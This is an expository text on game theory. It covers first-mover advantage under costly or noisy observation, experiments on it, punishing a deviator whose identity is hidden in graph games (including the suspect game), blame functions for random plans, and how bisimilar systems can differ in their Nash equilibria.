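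Suppose the follower in Bagwell's game can learn the leader's choice exactly by paying a small amount *k*. If he is sure what she will do, he has no reason to pay. She then has no reason to choose S, because he will not see it. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is again (C, C), and he does not look, even though looking creates subgames, one after he has seen S and one after he has seen C.

A mixed equilibrium again preserves the advantage if *k* is at most ½. The leader chooses S with probability 1 − *k*. The follower looks half the time and chooses S without looking the other half. Looking saves him a loss of 1 when the leader has chosen C, which happens with probability *k*, so his expected gain equals the *k* he gives up to look. The leader gets 5 from S. From C she gets 4 if he looks and 6 if he doesn't, which also averages 5.

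The advantage can disappear completely when the leader has more than two options. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, including the usual models of firms choosing outputs or prices, a small cost of looking leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower could not look at all. A simple output game helps to explain this. Let the price be 1 minus total output, with no production costs. If the leader produces *q*, a follower who has looked produces (1 − *q*)/2. A follower who has not looked produces some fixed amount *y*. If he looks with probability *l*, the leader's expected profit is

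*q*[1 − *q* − *l*(1 − *q*)/2 − (1 − *l*)*y*].

As a function of *q*, this has a single peak, so the leader has only one best output and never randomises. The follower can predict that output and so does not pay to look. Both firms therefore produce ⅓, as they would if they chose at the same time, and the leader's profit is 1/9. If looking were free and the follower always looked, the leader would produce ½ and earn ⅛.

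In other games, the follower cannot predict what he would see even if he can predict the leader's choice. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) compares two forms of competition for a prize. In what the paper calls a contest, the follower can pay to see the leader's effort, while in a tournament he can pay to see how effective that effort was. Any cost eliminates the value of commitment in the contest, but a small enough cost leaves it intact in the tournament, because effectiveness depends partly on luck and the follower cannot predict it from the leader's effort alone.

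The result for contests also depends on how the follower can observe the first mover's effort. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the follower can pay for a more or less precise signal of that effort, rather than only choosing whether to see it. A mixed equilibrium then fully preserves the value of commitment.

*The Fragility of Commitment* uses quantal-response equilibrium to show that bounded rationality can also restore the advantage. In such an equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. The follower can therefore never be certain what the leader has done, so information about the leader's action keeps some value.

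### Experiments with noisy signals

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The payoffs, in German marks, differed from Bagwell's but led to the same three equilibria. In each of three treatments, with error rates of 0, 1 and 10 per cent, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds. Another 11 leaders and 11 followers played ten rounds with an error rate of 10 per cent. Players kept their roles but never met the same opponent twice.

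To make the errors believable, the experimenters had each leader in the noisy treatments stick her choice inside an envelope and draw one of 100 numbered chips. They then wrote a correct or incorrect signal on the outside, depending on the number, and sealed the envelope. The follower wrote his choice on the envelope before opening it.

| Error rate | Leaders choosing S, first round | Leaders choosing S, last round | Both chose S, all rounds | Both chose C, all rounds |
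|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

A visible chance of error made leaders hesitate at first, but they moved towards S as they gained experience. An error rate of 1 per cent did not reduce the advantage. Leaders chose S more often than without noise, and Huck and Müller attribute the increase partly to boredom among students who had to repeat a very simple game. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

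Followers also departed from the equilibrium without randomness, in which they ignore the signal: after *s* they chose C only about 8 per cent of the time. Huck and Müller conclude that followers treated the signal as if it were the leader's actual choice, and that leaders learned to exploit this.

Whether people played the mixed equilibrium near (S, S) is less clear. Huck and Müller could not reject it for leaders in the final rounds, when 19 of 20 chose S at an error rate of 1 per cent and 9 of 11 at 10 per cent. For followers, the crucial prediction is how they respond to *c*, but only five received it in those two final rounds. Over all the rounds at 10 per cent, followers who received *c* chose S in 10 of 84 decisions, or 12 per cent, while the equilibrium predicts 37.5 per cent.

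Believing *c* was sensible in this experiment. It was correct in 75 of the 84 cases, because leaders chose C much more often than the equilibrium predicts, especially in the early rounds. The followers' behaviour therefore looks more like simple copying than the randomising of the mixed equilibrium, but it supported the same first-mover advantage.

*Noisy leadership* (Güth, Müller and Spiegel, 2006) reports experiments on two competing firms with another kind of imperfect observation. Followers saw the leader's action either perfectly or not at all, so they never received a false signal. Leaders had a larger advantage when followers were more likely to see their actions, as theory predicts, but the advantage was smaller than predicted.

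This difference in the signal also matters in Bagwell's game. Suppose that the follower sees the leader's choice with probability *v* and otherwise learns nothing. A subgame begins whenever he sees her choice, so subgame perfection requires him to match it. If he expects S, he also chooses S when he sees nothing. The leader then gets 5 from S and 6 − 2*v* from C, so she chooses S if *v* is at least ½. Neither player needs to randomise. If *v* is greater than ½, (S, S) is the only subgame-perfect outcome, because the leader gains more from the chance that the follower sees and matches S than the 1 she loses by choosing it. She therefore keeps her advantage when the follower misses her move 40 per cent of the time, but if he always receives a signal that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, there is an equilibrium in which she has no advantage.

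## Punishing when it is unclear who deviated

Bagwell's follower may misread the leader's action, but he knows the leader took it. When several players could have deviated from an agreed plan, the others may notice the deviation without knowing who is responsible. This can be a problem for the many equilibria that rest on a threat to punish whoever deviates, because a punishment that hurts one suspect may reward another.

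### Two suspects

Players 1 and 3 have an agreement and decide at the same time whether to keep it. If both keep it, the game ends. If at least one breaks it, player 2 chooses left or right. Player 2 gets the same payoff in every case and so has no reason to prefer either choice.

| | Player 1 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the agreement** | 1 | 1 |
| **Someone breaks it, player 2 answers left** | 0 | 3 |
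| **Someone breaks it, player 2 answers right** | 3 | 0 |

Suppose player 2 sees who broke the agreement. Player 2 can then plan to answer left if player 1 alone broke it and right if player 3 alone did. With this plan, either player would lower their own payoff from 1 to 0 by breaking the agreement alone. A proper subgame begins after each possible breach, and any answer is a best reply there because player 2's payoff does not depend on the answer. Keeping the agreement is therefore subgame perfect.

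Now suppose that player 2 learns only that someone broke the agreement. Every breach looks the same to player 2, who must therefore answer left with the same probability *q* after each. Player 1 expects 3(1 − *q*) from breaking the agreement alone, so he keeps it only if *q* is at least ⅔. Player 3 expects 3*q* from doing so, and keeps it only if *q* is at most ⅓. No value of *q* deters both, and in every equilibrium of this version someone is certain to break the agreement.

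When the deviator's identity is hidden, the game therefore loses subgames, and keeping the agreement is no longer a Nash equilibrium. Keeping the agreement thus fails both tests of subgame perfection.

The result depends on the payoff to a deviator whom player 2 fails to punish. If it were *R* instead of 3, the two conditions would be *R*(1 − *q*) ≤ 1 and *Rq* ≤ 1. Adding them gives *R* ≤ 2. When *R* is between 1 and 2, player 2 can protect the agreement by tossing a coin, but not by always giving the same answer.

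The agreement can also survive when player 2's information is imperfect. Suppose a breach by one player produces a hint that points to the wrong player with probability *e*. If player 2 acts on the hint, the deviator's expected payoff is 3*e*, so the agreement survives as long as *e* is at most ⅓. Unlike Bagwell's follower, player 2 cannot dismiss the hint as a false alarm, because it arrives only if someone has broken the agreement.

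If only one of players 1 and 3 broke the agreement, the other knows who it was. But asking them does not help player 2. Player 1 always wants player 2 to play right and player 3 always wants player 2 to play left, so each will accuse the other whether or not the accusation is true.

### Bouyer's game with coloured signals

In Bouyer's three-player game with yellow and green signals, punishment works even though one of the punishers does not know whom she is punishing. The players choose *a* or *b* at *v*₀, see the colour, and choose again. The signal is yellow at *v*₁ and *v*₂ and green at *v*₄ and *v*₅. Payoffs are in the order player 1, player 2, player 3:

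| First move | Vertex | Payoffs after the second round |
|---|---|---|
| (*a*, *a*, *a*) | *v*₁ | 1, 1, 0 if player 1 chooses *a*; 2, 0, 0 if she chooses *b* |
| (*a*, *b*, *a*) | *v*₂ | 1, 1, 0 if player 1 chooses *a*; 0, 1, 0 if she chooses *b* |
| (*b*, *a*, *a*) | *v*₃ | 3, 3, 3 |
| (*b*, *b*, *a*) | *v*₄ | 0, 0, 0 if players 2 and 3 choose differently; 2, 0, 0 if they choose alike |
| Any move in which player 3 chooses *b* | *v*₅ | 1, 0, 0 after (*a*, *a*, *a*); 0, 0, 1 if player 1 chooses *b* and player 2 chooses *a*; otherwise 0, 0, 0 |

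In the profile that Bouyer examines, the players choose (*a*, *b*, *a*), which leads to *v*₂ and a yellow signal. Player 1 then chooses *a*, and the payoffs are 1, 1, 0.

Player 2 could deviate to *a*, which leads to *v*₁. The signal is still yellow, so players 1 and 3 do not notice. Player 1 would like to choose *b* at *v*₁, where it would give her 2, but she has the same record at *v*₂, where *b* would give her 0. She chooses *a* at both, and player 2 still gets 1.

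Player 1 could deviate to *b*, which leads to *v*₄, and player 3 could deviate to *b*, which leads to *v*₅. Both vertices are green. Player 2 can infer from the colour that someone has deviated, but her record is *v*₀, (*b*, green) either way, so she must choose the same action at *v*₄ and *v*₅. Players 1 and 3 know more because each remembers her own action. If only one player has deviated, whichever of players 1 and 3 did not deviate knows that the other did.

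The profile has player 2 choose *a* after green. At *v*₄, player 3 chooses *b*, so players 2 and 3 have chosen differently and player 1 gets 0 instead of 1. At *v*₅, player 1 chooses *a*, which leaves player 3 with 0 whatever he does, the same as he gets if he does not deviate. If player 1 chose *b* at *v*₅, player 3 would get 1 and would gain by deviating.

Player 2 therefore contributes to both punishments without knowing which one is under way. The innocent suspect knows which one it is and completes it. The left-right game has no equilibrium of this kind because the innocent suspect has no further move in that game.

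Player 1 could also deviate in the second round by choosing *b* at *v*₂, but that would give her 0. No player can reach *v*₃, where everybody gets 3, by deviating alone, because players 1 and 2 would both have to change their actions. Choosing (*b*, *a*, *a*), which leads to *v*₃, is also a Nash equilibrium, since no other outcome gives anyone more than 2. All three players would prefer it to the equilibrium Bouyer analyses.

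### Subgames in the coloured game

None of the second-round decisions begins a proper subgame. At *v*₁ and *v*₂, only player 1's choice matters, and she cannot tell the two apart. After a green signal, player 2's choice matters, but for every first move that leads to green, another gives her the same record. At *v*₃, no decisions remain. Subgame perfection therefore requires only a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, and Bouyer's profile is one.

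The profile fails the every-history test because player 1 would do better to choose *b* after (*a*, *a*, *a*). Every other profile also fails, including those that lead to 3, 3, 3. To pass, player 1 must choose *b* at *v*₁ and *a* at *v*₂, but her record is the same at both. The same conflict arises in hidden matching pennies, but this game has good equilibria without randomness.

Sequential equilibrium is more useful here. When player 1 sees yellow after choosing *a*, she believes she is at *v*₂, because only a slip by player 2 could have led to *v*₁, so choosing *a* is optimal. After green, players 2 and 3 lose nothing by carrying out their parts of the punishment, and player 1 can only gain from *a* at *v*₅. With suitable choices after double deviations, the profile is therefore a sequential equilibrium.

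### The suspect game

Checking one profile in a game this small is easy. Finding an equilibrium in a large graph game is harder because it requires choosing a path, as well as a punishment for every deviation, given what each punisher knows. A standard approach converts the search into a game between two new players, Eve and Adam.

Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, developed this approach, which they call the suspect game, for games in which every player sees the vertices but not the actions. Eve tries to build a Nash equilibrium, and Adam tries to show that she has not. At each vertex, Eve proposes an action for every player. Adam then either follows her proposal to the next vertex or picks a vertex that some player could have reached by changing only their own action.

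If Eve proposes the move *m* at *v* and Adam goes to *v*′, the suspects are

Susp(*v*, *v*′, *m*) = {players *i* who have an action that, put in place of *m*(*i*), leads from *v* to *v*′}.

A player remains a suspect only if she could have been the sole deviator at every step so far. Eve must ensure that no remaining suspect gets more than she would have on the path Eve originally proposed.

In the left-right game, Eve proposes that players 1 and 3 keep the agreement, and Adam moves to the vertex where player 2 responds. Players 1 and 3 are both suspects, so Eve must hold each to a payoff of 1. She can't, because player 3 gets 3 if she proposes left and player 1 gets 3 if she proposes right. Adam therefore wins, and the agreement is not a pure (non-random) Nash equilibrium.

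*The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) notes that the suspect game is not exponentially larger than the original. This makes some problems easy to solve. Bouyer and colleagues show that if each player wants to visit some set of vertices infinitely often, one can decide in polynomial time whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists. If each player wants to visit such a set at least once, the problem is NP-complete. Strategies in their model depend only on the vertices visited, which is the signals-only convention. This restriction does not matter here because players do not randomise.

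### Eve, Adam and what the players know

The suspect game requires players to know where the token is. In the coloured game they may not know this, so Bouyer extends the construction to any public signal. Adam picks a signal instead of a vertex, and Eve's position records where the token could be for each possible deviator.

The set *S*(*A*) contains the vertices where play could be if player *A* has deviated. *S*(none) contains the vertex where play must be if nobody has deviated, and it is empty once the signals have revealed a deviation. At the start, *S*(none) contains *v*₀ and the other sets are empty. Each round then has three steps.

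1. Eve proposes a separate move for every combination of a suspect and a vertex. Write *M*(*v*, *A*) for her proposal if *A* has deviated and play is at *v*. Players must get the same action in situations they cannot tell apart, so *M*(*v*, *A*) and *M*(*w*, *B*) must give the same action to every player other than *A* and *B*.
2. Adam picks any signal that could follow if all players obey Eve or if one player deviates. If *A* has already deviated, only *A* may deviate again.
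3. The sets are updated. A vertex belongs to the new *S*(*A*) if a deviation by *A* alone, now or earlier, could have led there and produced the signals so far.

In the coloured game, Eve proposes (*a*, *b*, *a*) and Adam picks a colour:

| Adam's signal | Nobody deviated | Player 1 did | Player 2 did | Player 3 did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | *v*₂ | – | *v*₁ | – |
| Green | – | *v*₄ | – | *v*₅ |

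After yellow, Eve must propose moves for *v*₂ and *v*₁ that give player 1 the same action at both. After green, she can propose (*b*, *a*, *b*) at *v*₄ and (*a*, *a*, *a*) at *v*₅. Player 2 gets *a* at both, as the rule requires. Players 1 and 3 may get different actions at the two vertices because each is the deviator at one and innocent at the other.

Eve wins for a list of payoffs *p* if the play without deviations gives the players exactly *p* and, in every other play that Adam's signals allow, the player who deviated gets at most her payoff in *p*. If Eve makes the proposals above and proposes *a* for player 1 after yellow, *p* is 1, 1, 0. Player 1 gets 0 by deviating in either round, player 2 gets 1 and player 3 gets 0, so Eve wins. If she proposed *b* instead, player 1 would get 0 without deviating and could get 1 by switching to *a*, so Eve would lose.

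Bouyer's main theorem is that the original game has a pure Nash equilibrium with payoffs *p* if and only if Eve has a winning strategy for *p*. The proof depends on which players can distinguish two different histories that fit the same proposals and signals. A player who has deviated in neither history cannot tell them apart, because she has received the same signals in both and, given the restriction on Eve, has also chosen the same actions. If a player has deviated in one of them, she can distinguish them because she remembers choosing something other than what Eve proposed. The restriction therefore captures exactly what the players know, and one can translate an equilibrium into a strategy for Eve and back again.

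This requires a public signal. If players received different signals, one would also have to track what each player thinks the others have seen, and what she thinks they think she has seen. With a public signal, only the players' own actions are private, and since everyone knows the plan, the others know what a player has done if she has followed it.

### What one can compute

The theorem reduces a question about many players with partial information to one about two players who see everything. The two-player game can be exponentially larger than the original because Eve's positions contain sets of vertices.

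Bouyer solves this problem when payoffs are publicly visible, meaning that the public signals determine them. A deviation that never changes the signals then cannot change anyone's payoff, so only visible deviations matter. Once a deviation is visible, the set of suspects can shrink but not grow. For payoffs that depend only on the long run, one can therefore start with the positions that have the fewest suspects and work back to those with more.

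At each position, one calculates which combinations of upper limits Eve can impose on the suspects' payoffs. After a breach in the left-right game, for example, she can hold players 1 and 3 to 0 and 3 or to 3 and 0, but not to 1 and 1. One then looks for a path whose payoffs respect the limits at every position a visible deviation could reach.

Bouyer's results concern whether a game has a pure Nash equilibrium whose payoffs lie within given bounds. With private signals, the problem is undecidable even without the bounds, meaning no algorithm can solve it for every game.

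| Signal | Payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Win or lose, publicly visible | Solvable in exponential space, EXPTIME-hard |
| Public | Long-run average, publicly visible | Solvable in exponential space, EXPTIME-hard |
| Public | Long-run average, each player can calculate only her own | Undecidable with two players |
| Private | Win or lose, visible in the signals | Undecidable with three players |

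The win-or-lose results in the first row are for parity conditions, a standard way to describe goals in games that never end. EXPTIME-hard means that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, and the problem is this hard even with two players and a simple goal. In Bouyer's proof, one player has to recite the steps of a computation while the other secretly chooses one memory cell to check. The first player doesn't know which cell it is, so she has to remember all of them correctly.

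The result for private signals comes from distributed synthesis, where no algorithm can always determine whether two teammates with different information can reach a target whatever their opponent does. Bouyer gives each teammate a payoff of 1 if the team reaches the target and gives the opponent 1 if it doesn't. The team can force a win exactly when this game has an equilibrium in which both teammates get 1. Adding an opening round of matching pennies between a teammate and the opponent extends the result to whether any pure equilibrium exists.

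For long-run averages with a public signal, the proof starts from a game in which one player must choose her actions without seeing anything. The signal is uninformative as long as the second player cooperates, but he knows his own payoff because he remembers what he did. Bouyer regards this as a reason to require publicly visible payoffs. She expects the requirement to matter less for win-or-lose goals, since one could add the necessary information to Eve's positions.

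### Nash equilibrium, not subgame perfection

Eve checks whether a player gains by deviating, but not whether the punishers want to punish, so the method finds pure Nash equilibria and not subgame-perfect ones. In the entry game, Eve can propose that the entrant stay out and that the incumbent fight if the entrant comes in. An entrant that comes in is then the only suspect and gets −1 instead of 0, so Eve wins. Her strategy corresponds to "stay out, fight", which is not subgame perfect.

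In the coloured game this makes no difference to the subgame test, because the whole game is the only subgame in which anyone makes a decision. It can make a large difference in games where the signals often reveal the full history, because those games have many subgames.

The method also misses equilibria that need randomness. In the left-right game with a prize of 1.5, player 2 can protect the agreement only by randomising, so Eve loses although the agreement is a Nash equilibrium. Bouyer and colleagues consider only pure equilibria, partly because Ummels and Wojtczak had proved that the existence of randomised equilibria is undecidable. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) reports that, with bounds on the expected payoffs, the problem is undecidable even for games that are certain to end whatever the players do. An approximate version is decidable for these games.

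### When everybody knows who it was

Players who punish a deviator together often need common knowledge of who deviated. Suppose player 2 will punish only if she is sure that player 3 will too, and player 3 will punish only if he is sure that she will. Then both must know who deviated, know that the other knows, and so on. A fact is common knowledge in a group if it holds at the actual history and at every history that can be reached from it through a chain of steps, each between two histories that some member of the group cannot tell apart.

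In *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017) ask when players can agree on a plan that meets two conditions. If everybody follows the plan, play must stay within a given target set. If one player departs from it, visibly or invisibly, the others must at some point have common knowledge of who it was. These players may use their later actions to pass on what they know.

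This requirement is stronger than Bouyer's. When player 1 deviates in the coloured game, player 3 knows it but player 2 does not, so they punish her without first having common knowledge that she deviated. They succeed because the same action by player 2 works in both cases. If no such action exists, as in the left-right game, the players have to find out who deviated.

Berwanger and Ramanujam use a network of devices to show how difficult this can be. In each round, a device either beeps or stays silent, and a silent device hears whether at least one of its neighbours beeped. Detecting a deviation requires at least two witnesses, and the news must reach every other device by at least two routes that share no intermediate device. Detection is therefore impossible if removing a single device would split the network. The left-right game has a similar weakness, because the only witness to a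 deviation is the other suspect.

Whether an algorithm can find a detection plan depends on what the players cannot see. If they may be unable to see the vertices, the problem is undecidable. The proof again uses two players who must cooperate to reach a target against an opponent. Berwanger and Ramanujam make two copies of this game, and a different possible deviator plays the opponent in each. Both deviations produce the same signal, and the players learn which copy they are in only when they reach the target, so identifying the deviator requires solving the original problem.

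If all players always know the current vertex and only the actions are hidden, the problem becomes decidable. This case includes ordinary repeated games, which have only one vertex, even if the players receive private signals about each other's actions. The method adds a player called Nature, who secretly selects a possible deviator at the start and may later take over that player's actions. The players are then uncertain only about Nature's choice, which comes from a finite list. As play continues, they can rule out candidates but never add any, so an algorithm can keep track of which candidates each player still considers possible.

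*Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (Bouyer and Thomasset, 2019) studies players who see only some of the others' actions but can send messages along a communication graph. Simple messages are enough to characterise the pure Nash equilibria of these games. A player who sees someone deviate reports the deviator's name, and the others pass it on.

### Blame when the plan is random

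When the plan involves chance, it can be unclear who deviated even if everybody sees every action. Suppose the plan has Alice and Bob take turns tossing a fair coin and reporting the result. If the overall share of heads does not approach one half in the long run, an observer can check each person's share. But suppose instead that heads moves a counter one step right, tails moves it one step left, and the counter should keep returning to its starting point forever. With fair coins, it does so with probability 1. If it stops returning, no single toss proves that either of them deviated.

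Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2024) prove in *Identifying the Deviator* that an observer can still identify who deviated. In their general setting, several players follow random plans that should produce a sequence of actions in some target set. A blame function names one player for each sequence outside that set. Its error is at most δ if, no matter which single player deviates or how, the probability that play misses the target set and an innocent player is blamed is at most δ.

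If *n* players following their plans miss the target with probability less than ε, there is a blame function with an error of at most

δ = 2√((*n* − 1)ε).

If they reach it with probability 1, there is one with no error. With two players and ε equal to 0.0001, the bound is 0.02.

The square root cannot be avoided. Suppose that two players are each supposed to choose 1 with a small probability μ and otherwise 0, and that they miss the target only if both choose 1. If both are honest, they miss it with probability μ². If one deviates by always choosing 1, they miss it with probability μ, and the observer sees the same two 1s whichever player deviated. Any rule must blame one of them, so if the other is the deviator, the rule blames the wrong player with probability μ, the square root of the honest failure rate.

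To see where the upper bound comes from, suppose first that there are two players and the observer knows how each would deviate. For every sequence outside the target set, let Λ₁ and Λ₂ be the factors by which deviations by players 1 and 2 would make that sequence more likely than honest play does. The observer blames the player with the larger factor. Let *E* be the set of sequences for which this is player 2, and write *P* for probabilities under honest play. If player 1 is in fact the deviator, the probability of an error is the sum of Λ₁*P* over *E*, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

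(∑ Λ₁*P*)² ≤ (∑ Λ₁²*P*)(∑ *P*) ≤ (∑ Λ₁Λ₂*P*)(∑ *P*) ≤ *P*(*E*) < ε.

The second step holds because Λ₁ is no larger than Λ₂ on *E*, and the third because ∑ Λ₁Λ₂*P* is the probability of *E* if both players deviate, which is at most 1. So the error is below √ε. Alon and colleagues then use the minimax theorem to obtain one rule that works against all deviations. The factor of 2 arises because the rule must name one player for certain instead of choosing at random.

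The proof does not provide a practical way to find the rule. For games of fixed length, a linear program can calculate it, but the program's size is doubly exponential in the length. For the counter, Alon and colleagues construct a rule by hand. They consider a version in which the counter starts at 1 and the deviator tries to keep it from ever reaching −1. When the honest player moves left, the deviator has to compensate by moving right. If the deviator moves right too often overall, the imbalance is enough evidence against them. Otherwise the counter has to stay unusually close to zero. An honest toss raises the square of the counter's position by 1 on average, so the deviator's moves must bring the square back down, and the observer can detect this.

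The result can support agreements, though usually only approximately. Suppose that players 1 and 3 follow random plans for a fixed number of rounds and get 1 each if they reach the target. If they miss it, player 2 blames one of them and answers left or right as before. A deviator who misses the target with probability *m*, and both misses it and escapes blame with probability *w*, expects 1 − *m* + 3*w*. Since *w* is at most δ and cannot exceed *m*, this payoff is at most 1 + 2δ. An honest player expects more than 1 − ε, so deviating gains less than 2δ + ε.

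Flesch and Solan used the theorem to prove that every game in a broad class with random transitions has at least one subgame with such an approximate equilibrium. But the theorem requires an observer who sees every action, and it assumes that only one player deviates. It cannot help player 2 in the original left-right game, where a breach by player 1 looks exactly like a breach by player 3.

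## Two equivalent descriptions of a system with different equilibria

Player 2 in the left-right game can protect the agreement only if she can tell who broke it. In many computer-science models, players learn this from the sequence of states the game has passed through. A modeller can often describe the same system with more or fewer states, and *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2019) shows that this choice can determine whether a Nash equilibrium exists.

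### Bisimilarity

The systems are graph games like Bouyer's, with simultaneous moves. Each state, or vertex, has a label that lists the basic properties that are true there.

Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label, they allow the same moves, and each move leads from them to states that are also bisimilar. Two systems are bisimilar if their starting states are. An observer who sees only moves and labels cannot tell which of two bisimilar systems is running.

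For the formal definition, write λ(*s*) for the label of *s*, and *s* –*m*→ *s*′ if the move *m* leads from *s* to *s*′. A bisimulation is a relation *R* between the states of two systems that meets three conditions whenever *s R t*:

- λ(*s*) = λ(*t*).
- If *s* –*m*→ *s*′, then *t* –*m*→ *t*′ for some *t*′ with *s*′ *R t*′.
- If *t* –*m*→ *t*′, then *s* –*m*→ *s*′ for some *s*′ with *s*′ *R t*′.

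The systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates their starting states.

Bisimilar systems satisfy the same formulas of the standard temporal logics, which are formal languages for statements such as "*p* will eventually be true". Verification software relies on this when it merges duplicate parts of a system before analysing it, as it usually does to save work. Gutierrez and colleagues asked whether such a merger also preserves Nash equilibria.

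### An equilibrium that disappears

In the example, players 1 and 2 each choose *a* or *b* in the first round. If they choose the same action, player 3 wins and the game is effectively over. If they choose differently, they choose again in a second round, while player 3 names one of them and guesses his action. She wins if she guesses correctly; otherwise, the player she named wins.

Gutierrez and colleagues write these goals in temporal logic. Player 1 wants *p* to be true at some point, player 2 wants *q* to be true at some point, and player 3 wants both to stay false forever. The property *p* is true only in the final state where player 1 has won, and *q* is true only in the final state where player 2 has won.

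The smaller system has a single state, *s*, for the second round. The larger system has two, *s* and *s*′, with identical rules. Player 3 also guesses *a* or *b* in the first round, but her guess affects only which of these two states comes next:

| First actions of players 1 and 2 | Player 3 guesses *a* | Player 3 guesses *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *s*′ | *s* |
| *b*, *a* | *s* | *s*′ |

The two systems are bisimilar. The bisimulation relates both *s* and *s*′ in the larger system to *s* in the smaller one, and every other state to its counterpart.

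The larger system has a Nash equilibrium in which all three players choose *a* in the first round, so player 3 wins. If player 1 switches to *b*, play goes to *s*, where player 3 names player 2 in the second round, so player 1 cannot win. If player 2 switches to *b*, play goes to *s*′, where player 3 names player 1, so player 2 cannot win. Player 3 may lose to the player she names, but that does not give the deviator a reason to deviate.

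In the smaller system, player 3 has only one plan for the second round, because there is only one state. Suppose the plan is to name player 1 and guess *a*. Player 1 can win by choosing a different action from player 2 in the first round and *b* in the second, so in an equilibrium he must already be winning. But then player 3 could win instead by guessing his action correctly, so the profile is not an equilibrium. The same argument works for any other name and guess, so the smaller system has no equilibrium.

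The equilibrium in the larger system depends on player 3 treating *s* and *s*′ differently, although they have the same label and the same possible futures and differ only in how play reached them. Player 3 knows that she planned to guess *a* in the first round, so she can infer from the state who deviated. Merging the two states removes this information. Remembering her own first guess would not help her in the smaller system, because it does not reveal what the others did.

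### The role of randomness

This result concerns plans without randomness. In *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026) argue that such plans do not capture the essence of simultaneous choice, since even stone-paper-scissors has no equilibrium without randomness.

If players can randomize, the smaller system has an equilibrium. In the first round, player 1 chooses *a* and player 2 chooses *b*. In the second round, players 1 and 2 each toss a fair coin, and player 3 picks one of her four combinations of name and guess with equal probability. Players 1 and 2 then each win with probability ¼, and player 3 wins with probability ½. No player can do better by changing only their own plan.

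Even so, the two systems have different equilibrium outcomes. The larger one has an equilibrium in which player 3 is certain to win. In the smaller one, she must name at least one of the others with positive probability, and that player can always give himself some chance of winning. He would therefore deviate from any profile in which player 3 was certain to win.

### Four models of strategy

Gutierrez and colleagues compare strategies that depend on different records of the past. Run-based strategies depend on the states visited, computation-based strategies on the moves made, and trace-based strategies on the labels seen. Run-based strategies are the usual model in computer science and are a case of the signals-only convention, with the states as signals.

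A fourth model restricts state-based strategies by requiring a player to choose the same action after any two sequences of states that are bisimilar at every step. Gutierrez and colleagues call these strategies bisimulation-invariant and compare the restriction to information sets.

| What strategies depend on | Larger system | Smaller system | Does existence always carry over to bisimilar systems? |
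|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Yes |
| States | Equilibrium | None | No |
| States, with the same action after bisimilar sequences | None | None | Yes |
| Properties | None | None | Yes |

A move-based equilibrium in one system is also an equilibrium in any bisimilar system, because bisimilar systems allow exactly the same sequences of moves. Every move-based strategy in one system is therefore also a strategy in the other, and a profile produces the same moves in both. A deviation that benefits a player in one system also benefits that player in the other. In the example, player 3 can see which player chose *b*, so she can name the innocent player even if there is only one second-round state.

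The argument for property-based strategies is similar, because bisimilar systems also produce the same sequences of labels. Here player 3 cannot distinguish *s* from *s*′ even in the larger system, so neither system has the equilibrium.

State-based strategies have no such direct correspondence because the two systems may have different states. A strategy that gives different actions at *s* and *s*′ has no counterpart in the system where those states are merged. The bisimulation-invariant model excludes these strategies, and the remaining ones match one to one between the two systems. It still allows more strategies than the property-based model, because a player can distinguish two states that have the same label now but different possible futures.

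If nobody randomises, giving players more detailed records can add equilibria but cannot remove any. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that a property-based equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players may use states or moves, and that a state-based equilibrium remains one when they may use moves. A deviator can do just as well with the coarser record, as in Bouyer's remark about deviations. More detailed records help the punishers, who have to respond to different deviations.

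The results for moves and properties also hold for nondeterministic systems, in which the same move can lead to different states. A player's goal then concerns the whole set of possible outcomes.

### Games in which state-based strategies are safe

With two players, state-based equilibria carry over if the goals depend only on properties, as all goals in temporal logic do. In such a game, a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player who misses her goal would miss it whatever she did. Her opponent's strategy therefore already stops her, and with only two players, the opponent never has to work out whom to stop. Gutierrez and colleagues show how to convert this strategy into one that works in both systems. They group the sequences of moves that the new strategy must treat alike, pick a representative from each group, and have the new strategy respond to every sequence in the group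 as the original responds to the representative.

This covers many verification problems, in which one player represents a program and the other represents an environment that tries to make it fail.

If the two players' goals depend on states, the result also requires that the goals treat two sequences of moves alike whenever both sequences take either system through the same states. The goals must also treat two sequences alike if a chain of such pairs connects them.

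The result can fail with two players if their goals depend on moves. Suppose player 1 can start with *a*, which makes player 2 win, or with *b* or *c*, which lead to a second round. In that round, player 2 makes one of two kinds of guess. After *b*, player 1 can win only against the first kind, and after *c* only against the second. If *b* and *c* lead to different states, player 2 can always choose the kind that stops player 1 from winning, and there is an equilibrium in which player 1 starts with *a*. If they lead to the same state, there is no equilibrium, because player 2 can tell that player 1 deviated from *a* but not whether he chose *b* or *c*.

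State-based strategies are also safe in iterated Boolean games with any number of players. Each player controls some true-or-false variables and sets them in every round. The new state's label shows all the settings, and so the entire move. Two bisimilar sequences of states must therefore be identical, so all the models of strategy coincide.

### A stricter notion of equivalence

Another approach is to keep the strategies and change which systems count as equivalent. Gutierrez and colleagues note that their example is also a counterexample for alternating bisimulation, an equivalence that compares what individual players can do. *Bisimulations for Logics of Strategies* (Belardinelli, Dima and Murano, 2018) defines stricter equivalences for games in which players see every state and strategies are state-based.

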